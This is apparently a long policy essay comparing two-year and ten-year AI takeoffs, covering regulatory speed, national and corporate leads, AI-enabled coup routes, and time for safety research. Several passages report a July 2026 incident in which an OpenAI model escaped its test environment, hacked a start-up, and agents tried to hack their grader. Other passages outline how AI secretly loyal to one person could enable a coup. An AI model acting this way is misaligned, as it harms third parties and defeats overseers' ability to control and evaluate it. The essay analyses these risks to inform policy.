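This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two takeoffs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the compressed century to follow once AI can match human researchers, which is near the end of a takeoff as Davidson defines it. A two-year takeoff could therefore lead to a century of change over the next decade. A ten-year takeoff might lead to the same fast decade, but governments would have had eight more years to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that human decisions would struggle to keep up with faster progress, but not that faster progress is worse overall.

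### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. Lawmakers therefore added such rules during the negotiations. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

The EU AI Act's bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. If nobody postpones them again, the Act's main duties will start more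 than six and a half years after the Act was proposed.

A two-year takeoff that started on the day the Act was proposed would have ended eight months before lawmakers agreed on a text. In a ten-year takeoff with the same start, AI would have been able to do about 46 percent of intellectual tasks when the Act came into force and about 73 percent when the first high-risk duties began. Ten years is barely long enough to pass such a law and see how it works.

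The Act may have taken unusually long, because it covers 27 countries and many industries. The amendment took only about eight months from proposal to law. It had a narrower purpose and a fixed deadline, and it postponed duties, which is easier than designing them.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

The US government acted much faster in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

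Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards against hacking, and argued that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the danger serious and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

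Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. Four days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

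The Commerce Department could move this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send such a letter without first publishing a draft or inviting comments.

### Whether short takeoffs favour presidents over parliaments

A short takeoff would seem to leave most decisions to presidents and ministers if a department can withdraw a model in hours and a parliament needs years to regulate one. The recent history of American export controls fits this account. These controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, so the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access. Five months later the bill still wasn't law, and the Commerce Department restricted remote access without it.

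The courts were slow too. A legal-technology company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain", partly because people who query a model never receive the model itself. Before the June letter, Just Security had argued that courts would immediately block any compulsory permit system that lacked a plausible legal basis. But a government can do a lot in 18 days, and if a company gives in to informal pressure, as OpenAI did, there may be no formal order to challenge.

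Even so, the executive depended on earlier legislation. The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. A legislature that is too slow to write rules during a takeoff can still decide beforehand how much power the executive will have, and on what conditions.

The June events are also weak evidence about the effect of takeoff length, because nobody knew how long the takeoff would be or whether one had begun. Congress had had more than three years since ChatGPT's release to create a general system for approving or blocking powerful models. European lawmakers passed the AI Act in about the same time. A longer takeoff gives lawmakers more time to act, but a divided legislature may still leave the decisions to the president.

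Outsiders can sometimes influence the executive as quickly as it acts. The White House had planned to sign an earlier version of the June order, with technology executives present, 12 days before it signed the final one. According to Lawfare, it cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. The earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and the final order allowed 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

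Executive discretion is therefore likely at the start of either takeoff. In a ten-year takeoff, courts could rule on the early decisions and a legislature could replace them with a proper procedure, which both Rozenshtein and Anthropic want. In a two-year takeoff, improvised decisions might be all the regulation there is, and outsiders would have little time to find out what the policy was. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the existing pattern of case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions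 About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear even which models it covered.

### Laws passed in a crisis

The timetables above come from ordinary politics, but legislatures move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief package worth about $2.2 trillion, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. The British Parliament passed its Coronavirus Act in six days. At that speed, legislatures could pass dozens of laws even during a two-year takeoff.

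Crisis laws work best for paying out money through existing channels and for giving governments temporary powers. The CARES Act used the tax authorities to send cheques and the states' unemployment offices to pay extra benefits. Many states' computer systems couldn't work out a percentage of each person's former wage, and Congress couldn't replace them in the fortnight it took to change the law. It instead added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, so many people received more than they had earned at work.

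In a two-year takeoff, governments could probably send money to people who lose their jobs, but they would find it much harder to set up a competent AI regulator, agree on technical standards or expand retraining. Laws passed quickly also tend to leave difficult choices to the executive. The CARES Act, for example, gave the Treasury about $500 billion for loans and guarantees, with considerable freedom over the terms. Emergency legislation would therefore keep parliaments involved in a short takeoff but do little to limit executive discretion.

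A crisis also needs an event that everyone notices. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test escaped its restricted environment and hacked a technology start-up. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" within days. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, but the incident gave them a reason to act. A ten-year takeoff might have fewer such shocks each year, so legislatures could spend much of the extra time doing nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people may not agree that anything serious is happening.

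### Officials with AI

AI could also help officials work faster by summarising thousands of public comments, comparing drafts, checking benefit claims and answering a minister's technical questions at any hour. These tasks take up much of a government's working time, and AI would get better at them during the takeoff.

AI can't shorten a statutory notice period or bring an election forward. It can suggest compromises between political parties, but the parties still have to accept them. If AI could have instantly done the work that filled half of the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force, the rest would still have taken almost 20 months. In a two-year takeoff, a law that took that long would come into force when AI could do about 85 percent of intellectual tasks, and companies would still need time to comply. Lobbyists and litigants could also use AI to produce more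 objections for officials to answer.

Governments also have to let officials use the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in March 2025 that civil servants doing sensitive work in the US and Britain couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. They suggest changing procurement and confidentiality rules and training staff before the need is urgent. A year's delay in buying software would take up half of a two-year takeoff but only a tenth of a ten-year one.

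### Rules written in advance

A government can legislate for a takeoff before one begins. American law already extends unemployment benefits without a new vote when a state's unemployment passes certain thresholds. A legislature could set up income support that starts when job losses in office work reach a given level, or require AI companies to report specified results as soon as they see them. It could also set in advance how long an emergency order against a model may last and how soon a court must review the order.

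This is the best remedy for a two-year takeoff, because the slow part happens before the takeoff starts. It also suits agreements that will be harder to reach once people know who has gained from AI, including limits on seizures of power by a small group. But it covers only problems that lawmakers can foresee. The original AI Act proposal was meant to set rules for the future, but within two years the most important AI product was one it hadn't specifically provided for. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have predicted many of the main challenges of their compressed century.

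Automatic rules also need a measurable trigger that companies can't easily manipulate. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest acting once AI has automated 50 percent of the labour of machine-learning researchers, but that would be hard to establish from outside a company. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied so much with the method that, if a law had taken effect at a doubling, lawyers could have argued either that it applied or that it didn't. Unemployment is easier to measure, but it would trigger a response only after many people had lost their jobs.

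### More time to block a response

A ten-year takeoff would give companies, professions and other organised groups more time to weaken laws they dislike. Before the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, leaders of large European companies had publicly asked for a pause. The delay also happened because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Still, the long gap between passing the Act and applying these rules gave opponents time to reopen the debate. If the rules had applied immediately, opponents would have had less time to fight them before people could see their benefits.

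However, organised groups may gain even more from a short takeoff. The executives who objected to the June order acted by phone in less than two weeks, while voters, displaced workers and new campaign groups usually take years to organise. In a short takeoff, opponents of regulation also don't have to delay a law for as long before it no longer matters. If they had an 80 percent chance of blocking it in each two-year Congress, they would have only a 33 percent chance of blocking it through all five Congresses of a ten-year takeoff.

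That calculation assumes that the outcome in one Congress doesn't affect the next, but a group that wins once is more likely to win again, and AI companies might be far richer and more influential by the fifth Congress than by the first. If their chance of blocking the law rose from 80 percent in the first Congress to 95 percent in each later one, they would block it in all five about 65 percent of the time. The extra years would still help supporters of the law, but much less than if each outcome were independent.

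## The balance of power between companies and countries

Fast progress could leave rival companies and countries behind as well as legislatures. In past technology races, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, another guide to Bostrom's book. The value of such a lead depends on how fast technology is changing:

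lead in technology = lead in time × pace of progress

Suppose a takeoff contains 100 years of technological progress at the old human pace, spread evenly. A six-month lead is then worth 25 years of technology in the two-year case and 5 years in the ten-year case.

Progress would probably speed up during the takeoff. In the next table, its pace starts at the old human rate and grows by a constant percentage, chosen so that the whole takeoff still contains 100 years of progress.

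| Value of a six-month lead | Two-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pace, at any point | 25 years | 5 years |
| Accelerating pace, six months in | 1.1 years | 0.5 years |
| Accelerating pace, halfway through | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Accelerating pace, at the end | 76 years | 17 years |

A rival six months behind would seem close for most of either takeoff. But in the two-year case, the leader has made only 24 years' worth of progress with six months to go, so the rival will have made only that much when the leader finishes.

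With a stronger feedback loop, the same lead in time leaves a follower further behind. In the earlier example, when the leader reaches a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a follower six months behind has a 756-fold gain if E is 0.9 but only an 11-fold gain if E is 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. In that case, even a one-day lead would eventually be enormous.

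### How large a lead would be decisive

Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a lead of 30 years might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, rather than the centuries that Cotra describes. New types of warship repeatedly made fleets obsolete within a decade or so, and Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the whole world of 1910. On this account, no country conquered the world in the industrial era because none got 30 years ahead of all the others.

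If 30 years is the right figure, the leader needs to be about seven months ahead in a steady two-year takeoff and three years ahead in a steady ten-year one. If the takeoff accelerates, the lead needed by the end falls to six and a half weeks in the two-year case and eleven and a half months in the ten-year case. Almost any leader would be far enough ahead in the accelerating two-year case. The ten-year case requires a longer lead, but still one within the historical range.

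The comparison with 1939 overstates the leader's advantage, because Germany had already built its tanks and trained their crews. After a two-year takeoff driven by software, a country could have designs far ahead of their time but much the same army as before. Most of Kokotajlo's examples also predate nuclear missiles, which might let a country decades behind destroy its attacker's cities.

The formula has a more basic problem, which Kokotajlo acknowledged in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). A lead in ideas is different from a lead in time. If a company has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 a year, the company is a year ahead. Once the rival is discovering 1,000 a year, the same secrets put the company only about five weeks ahead.

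Kokotajlo compares the race between AI projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. If every project keeps its discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo still thinks one company could gain a decisive advantage in a takeoff lasting several years if it did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start.

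The figures of 25 and 5 years apply only if the leader and its rivals each make their own progress. If they mostly share public research, the leader's advantage is its secrets, and the same secrets would put it the same number of years of technology ahead in either takeoff. Companies are more likely to make their own progress in a two-year takeoff, because it would probably run on software developed inside a few of them. A ten-year takeoff that depends on chips, factories and robots would involve far more firms, and they would find it harder to keep secrets.

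### Powerful rivals

Christiano expects rivals to have powerful AI too. In a contribution to Grace's guide, he points out that inventors usually sell a new technology because it's more useful when more people use it. Even in wartime, allies have reasons to share it. A small group that kept AI to itself would also have to do research faster than everyone else combined. A group with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The $1 billion figure dates from 2014, and a company spending $100 billion a year would need to become only about 100 times as productive. But in a gradual takeoff, its competitors would also make large gains.

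Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that nearly equal technology means nearly equal power. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of their debate, he asks for an example of an earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. There was an almost-critical nuclear pile only an hour before the first critical one. An AI that falls just short of an important threshold might likewise give its owner very little power.

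These examples show that thresholds can exist, but not that AI has one that matters for world domination. If AI does have one, a leader six months ahead would spend six months alone beyond it in either takeoff, but would get much more done in that time in the two-year takeoff.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree less about countries than about companies. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight a government, because it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism.

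Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that a slow takeoff is more likely to leave power spread among many actors. Commercial developers would probably license copies of their AI, and competitors would have time to catch up. This would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now, and a fault in any one system would be less likely to decide the outcome. But they think it's unclear whether having many actors is better overall.

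One reason for doubt is that many actors find it harder to agree on limits. A single world authority could forbid a dangerous experiment, whereas competitors might each run it for fear that another would do so first. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes many actors in many countries developing AI at breakneck speed, with "commercial and geopolitical rivalries" drawing attention away from the dangers to humanity. A ten-year takeoff would give competitors more time to agree, but it would also prolong the competition. If one of them won, the competition would end, but everyone else would depend on the winner's intentions.

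### Copying, secrecy and export controls

The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If copying an AI breakthrough took that long, a two-year takeoff would be over before the first copy was ready, while a ten-year takeoff would leave time for two rounds of copying. Copying software may be much quicker, but Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to speed up far less than technology does, because they still depend on people and institutions.

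Rivals can often copy technology without spying. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. When a company sells access to its AI, customers can train their own models on the answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

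Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far behind a rival can fall. If the best open model is nine months behind the leader, a rival with enough chips doesn't have to be further behind than that. But at a steady pace, a nine-month gap amounts to 37.5 years of technological progress in a two-year takeoff and 7.5 years in a ten-year one.

A company can protect its lead by keeping its best AI to itself, but then it loses sales. Kokotajlo thinks a leading project could survive for around five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. That would cover all of a two-year takeoff but only half of a ten-year one. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out.

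Secrets may become easier to keep once AI does the research. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once no human knew the important details, because there would be nobody to recruit as a spy. But in a ten-year takeoff, human researchers would know those details for several more years, so rivals would have longer to steal them.

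Export controls on chips would widen a lead, and could do so quickly. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, then after two years a country that could get no new chips would have less than a tenth of the capacity it would otherwise have had. The controls might therefore be decisive in a two-year takeoff. In a ten-year takeoff, the country would have time to build its own chip industry, partly by copying foreign methods, so the controls might encourage a strong competitor.

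### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also come to dominate without a sudden jump in technology or a war, just by growing faster than everyone else. At present, a large economy and a small one that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Forethought argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce still more output. In a simple version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, and its output after t years is:

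Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is initial output and k sets the strength of the feedback. Two countries that don't trade or share technology might start with 60 and 40 percent of their combined output. If the larger one initially grows at 10 percent a year, its share reaches 67 percent after five years, 86 percent after nine and 98 percent shortly before year ten. At year ten the formula gives infinite output for the larger country, so it can only describe part of the process.

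Trade weakens this argument because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the others if they traded with one another, and the US has a quarter. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the US to about 70 percent. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

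Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if output fell by two-thirds everywhere, the leader would keep its share of the world total, and at very high growth rates its output would soon recover.

A stronger objection is that technology spreads, and countries that are behind can copy it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would earn more by helping foreign firms, such as German firms building robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A bloc of allies might make that effort against authoritarian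 rivals, or a group that had seized power might do so for its own ends.

Followers don't always catch up. Income per person was about 5 times as high in Britain as in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*. New technology did reach Mali, but so slowly that the gap grew for two centuries. This is weaker evidence about the US and China, because China can already copy advanced technology quickly.

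In either takeoff, most of this growth would come after AGI, so the takeoff would mainly determine who was ahead when that later growth began. After a two-year takeoff, one country might have a near-monopoly on the best AI but an ordinary share of the world's factories. After a ten-year takeoff, other countries would already be using AI, and several might have strong AI of their own.

A monopoly on AI might not last long enough to turn into economic dominance. Forethought imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital trying to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. The company would have to double its capital every month to do so within nine months. Forethought initially expected capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. It later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because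 AI would have moved well beyond AGI by then.

A country with a temporary lead could also make it permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have far more energy than all countries combined have today.

### Capturing a country from within

A small group could also use a temporary lead in AI against its own country. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and soldiers or officials sometimes refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this protection.

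- A president or general could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to one person, then have them build the same loyalty into later systems, including ones that armies buy.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack military robots or design weapons.

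The last of these would be especially dangerous in a two-year takeoff. Suppose a group has six months of exclusive access to AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person and works around the clock. Each copy could do about 15 years' worth of human thinking, and a large company might run millions of copies. The group's AI could do just as much in a ten-year takeoff, but auditors, courts and rival companies would have AI much closer to the group's own. In the two-year case, the group might have finished before outsiders understood what its AI could do.

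The other two routes depend on governments and armies using AI widely, and few armies could replace most of their soldiers in two years. A group seizing power might not need to replace that many, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Still, a ten-year takeoff would give more leaders the chance to staff the government and army with AI systems loyal to them, perhaps during a war or other emergency when scrutiny is weak.

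A ten-year takeoff would also leave more time to prepare defences against a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend independent checks for hidden loyalties, several suppliers of military AI, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. These measures have to be in place before AI can seriously help a coup. If governments adopted them early, the risk of a coup would probably be much lower in a ten-year takeoff than in a two-year one. Otherwise the slower takeoff could be as dangerous, because the opportunity for a coup would last for years. A coup in a country that dominated the world could also give the coup's leaders control of every other country.

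### Estimates by arrival date

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives rough numbers for some of these risks, showing how the outcome might vary with the date AI fully automates AI research, not with how long the takeoff lasts. The two authors each made their own estimates, which leave out takeover by AI systems.

| | By 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
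| US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Coup in the US, if the US is dominant | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Value of the future, first author | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Value of the future, second author | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The first three rows are the first author's estimates. The "value of the future" is roughly the chance of a future close to the best possible one. Each author multiplies the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, leaving people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later mistakes in how society develops and combines its values. (The first author's published inputs for 2045 give 0.16, rather than 0.14, but this doesn't change the order.)

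Both authors rate the middle date highest, at 29 and 54 percent better than 2027. The main danger shifts over time from a coup in a dominant US to a dominant China. The first author assumes that if China became dominant, there would be a 50 percent chance of fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources. With the figures in the table, a coup in a dominant US contributes about 19 percentage points of this risk in 2027, and a dominant China contributes 5. In 2045, the coup contributes about 2 points and a dominant China about 25. The low value for 2045 therefore depends heavily on the 50 percent assumption, which is a guess about how China would use its power.

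The authors call several of their inputs "illegible guesses" and admit that on another day they might have rated the earliest date highest. They also expect later takeoffs to be slower, which they think offers some protection against coups. But governments would also be better prepared by then, so a slower takeoff can't explain all of the fall in coup risk from 22 to 7 percent. A ten-year takeoff that began in 2025 and a two-year takeoff that began in 2033 could both reach full automation of AI research in 2035, and both would have the same value under these estimates.

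## Time to make AI safe, and proposals to gain more of it

Forethought's estimates leave out the possibility that AI systems themselves take control. Developers try to prevent this through alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the aims they intended, and use monitoring and security to limit the damage if alignment fails. A ten-year takeoff would give them five times as long for this work as a two-year one. How much safer the extra time would make the outcome depends on what they can do with it and on what else happens in the meantime.

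### What researchers gain from a longer takeoff

Before a takeoff, safety researchers have to guess what kind of AI they will need to control. In a slow takeoff they could study systems close to the dangerous ones, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord think could make the research several times more valuable. Concern would also spread, and if people came to see the danger as imminent, society might do perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before.

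In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them.

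The damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities could take over the entire internet. A longer takeoff gives people more time between the harmless version of a failure and the catastrophic one. If the catastrophic version requires AI that can do another 20 percent of intellectual tasks, and AI's share of tasks rises in a straight line, people have six months in a two-year takeoff and two and a half years in a ten-year one.

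A longer takeoff also gives researchers more time with each generation of models. If ten generations separate the start of the takeoff from AGI, a new one arrives about every 10 weeks in the two-year case and every year in the ten-year case. If a team needs six months to understand a failure and test a remedy, two newer generations would already be out by the time it finished in the faster takeoff. In the slower one, the team could try the remedy on the next model, see whether it still worked, and change it if it didn't.

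Buck Shlegeris explains in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that these gains change what safety researchers should work on. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about it have to do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in ordinary products, and companies fix them for commercial reasons. Shlegeris expects companies to use simple versions of many proposed safety methods by default, such as having existing models help evaluate new ones. Researchers who look further ahead should then focus on what those companies will miss.

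Neither essay directly compares two years with ten. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's fast takeoff lasts months, weeks or days, and Shlegeris contrasts worlds in which AI is or isn't "already a really big deal" just before AGI. Even a two-year takeoff would offer some of the benefits they describe, because it starts when AI can already do a fifth of all intellectual work. The events of 2026 had already produced embarrassing failures and a good deal of public alarm.

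Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people should push for a slow takeoff, but that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one, because so few others would have time to help in a fast takeoff. They also point out that the safest design might not be the easiest to understand. AI modelled closely on the brain could be very opaque, but if it couldn't understand itself either, it might improve itself more slowly.

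### Calendar time and useful time

AI can do safety research too, so a two-year takeoff could include far more safety work than people alone could do in two years. But AI doesn't speed up every part of the work equally. A 12-month project might need six months of thinking and programming, four of experiments and two of careful checking by people. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.6 months.

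A team could then complete three such projects one after another in a two-year takeoff and 18 in a ten-year one. To fit ten projects into two years, each would have to take at most 2.4 months, and checking alone takes two months. The company could run thousands of projects side by side, but that wouldn't help a researcher who needs the result of one before designing the next.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the extra amount of work done in a slow takeoff to matter more than the chance to do it in sequence. AIs that can do research weaken that argument, because they could do an enormous amount of work in either a fast or a slow takeoff. A ten-year takeoff would still add time for long experiments, human checking, and ideas that depend on earlier ideas.

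Safety methods are hard to check because they can pass a test without working. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) builds a model around a similar problem in AI research generally, where somebody has to judge whether a better score reflects a real improvement. In the model, AI automates nearly all white-collar work by June 2027 if it acquires this judgement as fast as its other research skills, and by February 2029 if it acquires it at a sixth of that speed. The extra 20 months would only partly help safety, because safety research most needs the same judgement that AI would be slow to acquire.

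The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people will remain a bottleneck and considers this a good thing. Narayanan expects AI to take over the tasks people understand well enough to specify, while people do the hard-to-formalise work in between. People can stay in control without supervising every task if they have enough points at which to intervene. This arrangement could fail if AI built its own successors in a closed loop, so Narayanan would regulate that loop rather than computing power or superintelligence. A company in a two-year takeoff would have a strong incentive to remove the human bottleneck, because its staff would be slowing it down.

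### More time for things to go wrong

A ten-year takeoff would give more time to safety researchers, but also to everyone else. New companies could enter the race, employees could leave to found others, and thieves could steal models that were already dangerous. Each new developer would add to the competitive pressure on the rest, and some would be less careful than today's leaders. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With a gap that small, if a dangerous ability appeared halfway through a ten-year takeoff, several companies would have it for at least four years before the takeoff ended.

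An example with invented numbers shows how these dangers trade off against safety work. In it, a two-year takeoff carries a 40 percent risk that misaligned AI takes over. Each extra year lets researchers reduce that risk but adds a 2 percent risk of some other disaster, such as the theft or misuse of a powerful model.

| Extra time | Total risk if takeover risk halves every year | Total risk if takeover risk halves every five years |
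|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| 2 years | 14% | 33% |
| 4 years | 10% | 29% |
| 8 years | 15% | 26% |

If safety work goes quickly, about four extra years are best, and a ten-year takeoff is too long. If it goes slowly, eight extra years are about right, but the total risk stays high. People who think alignment is hard therefore have more reason to want a ten-year takeoff, even though they have less reason to feel safe in one. If halving the takeover risk took more than about 23 years, any extra time would do more harm than good.

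### The case for an early start

The argument that AI companies should start early so that they can go slowly later relies on time during a takeoff being worth more than time before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs this argument in detail but doesn't fully endorse it. The paper accepts that a late start followed by an equally slow takeoff would be even safer, but argues that a late start makes a slow takeoff less likely.

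One reason is coordination. When they wrote, only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all Western and most openly concerned about AI risk. The other reason is the risk of an overhang, which is computing power that nobody is yet using for large AI models. If a government banned large training runs for five years while factories kept making chips, the first company to resume could jump several generations at once. Continuous progress matters to the argument because researchers hope to use each generation of AI to align the next, which works better if the next is only a little more capable.

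One commenter guesses that a pause adds six months of development time before the takeoff but removes three months during it. On that guess, a pause is worthwhile unless time during the takeoff is more than twice as valuable as time before it. Another commenter thinks it is about ten times as valuable for alignment, in which case the pause would not be worthwhile.

The main objection is that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another is that governments could restrict chip factories as well as training runs, and a chip supply chain spread over many countries is easy to slow down.

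By late 2026 the argument was weaker than when it was first made. The early start had happened, but Chinese developers were close behind, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggested a takeoff nearer two years than ten. The claim that time during a takeoff is especially valuable has held up better. Amodei makes the same point with a comparison to bacteria, and concludes from it that companies should slow down now.

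### Warnings in late 2026

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Mowshowitz reports that in an interview that month, Christiano described a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mowshowitz thinks that people losing control of the future during 2027 is unlikely but a realistic possibility, and has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it that year.

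Narayanan, by contrast, doubts that AI research is close to an intelligence explosion. Software companies have let AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and have sped up only moderately.

Christiano's warning concerns a date and doesn't show how much a longer takeoff would reduce the risk. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Both could be right. In the example above, two extra years with fast progress reduce the takeover risk alone from 40 to 10 percent, which is a great reduction but still leaves a terrible risk.

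### Proposals from inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later reached 1,386. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself. They reasoned that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Shengjia Zhao, one of the signatories, added that a bad implementation could make things worse. Anthropic endorsed the letter and Amodei signed it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

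Amodei's September essay went further and called for companies to slow down. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and their companies would then agree on limits and try to reach an understanding with authoritarian countries, where compliance would be harder to check.

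*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law for frontier AI companies. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without adequate safety measures. The most novel part would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model before using that model to improve future ones. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

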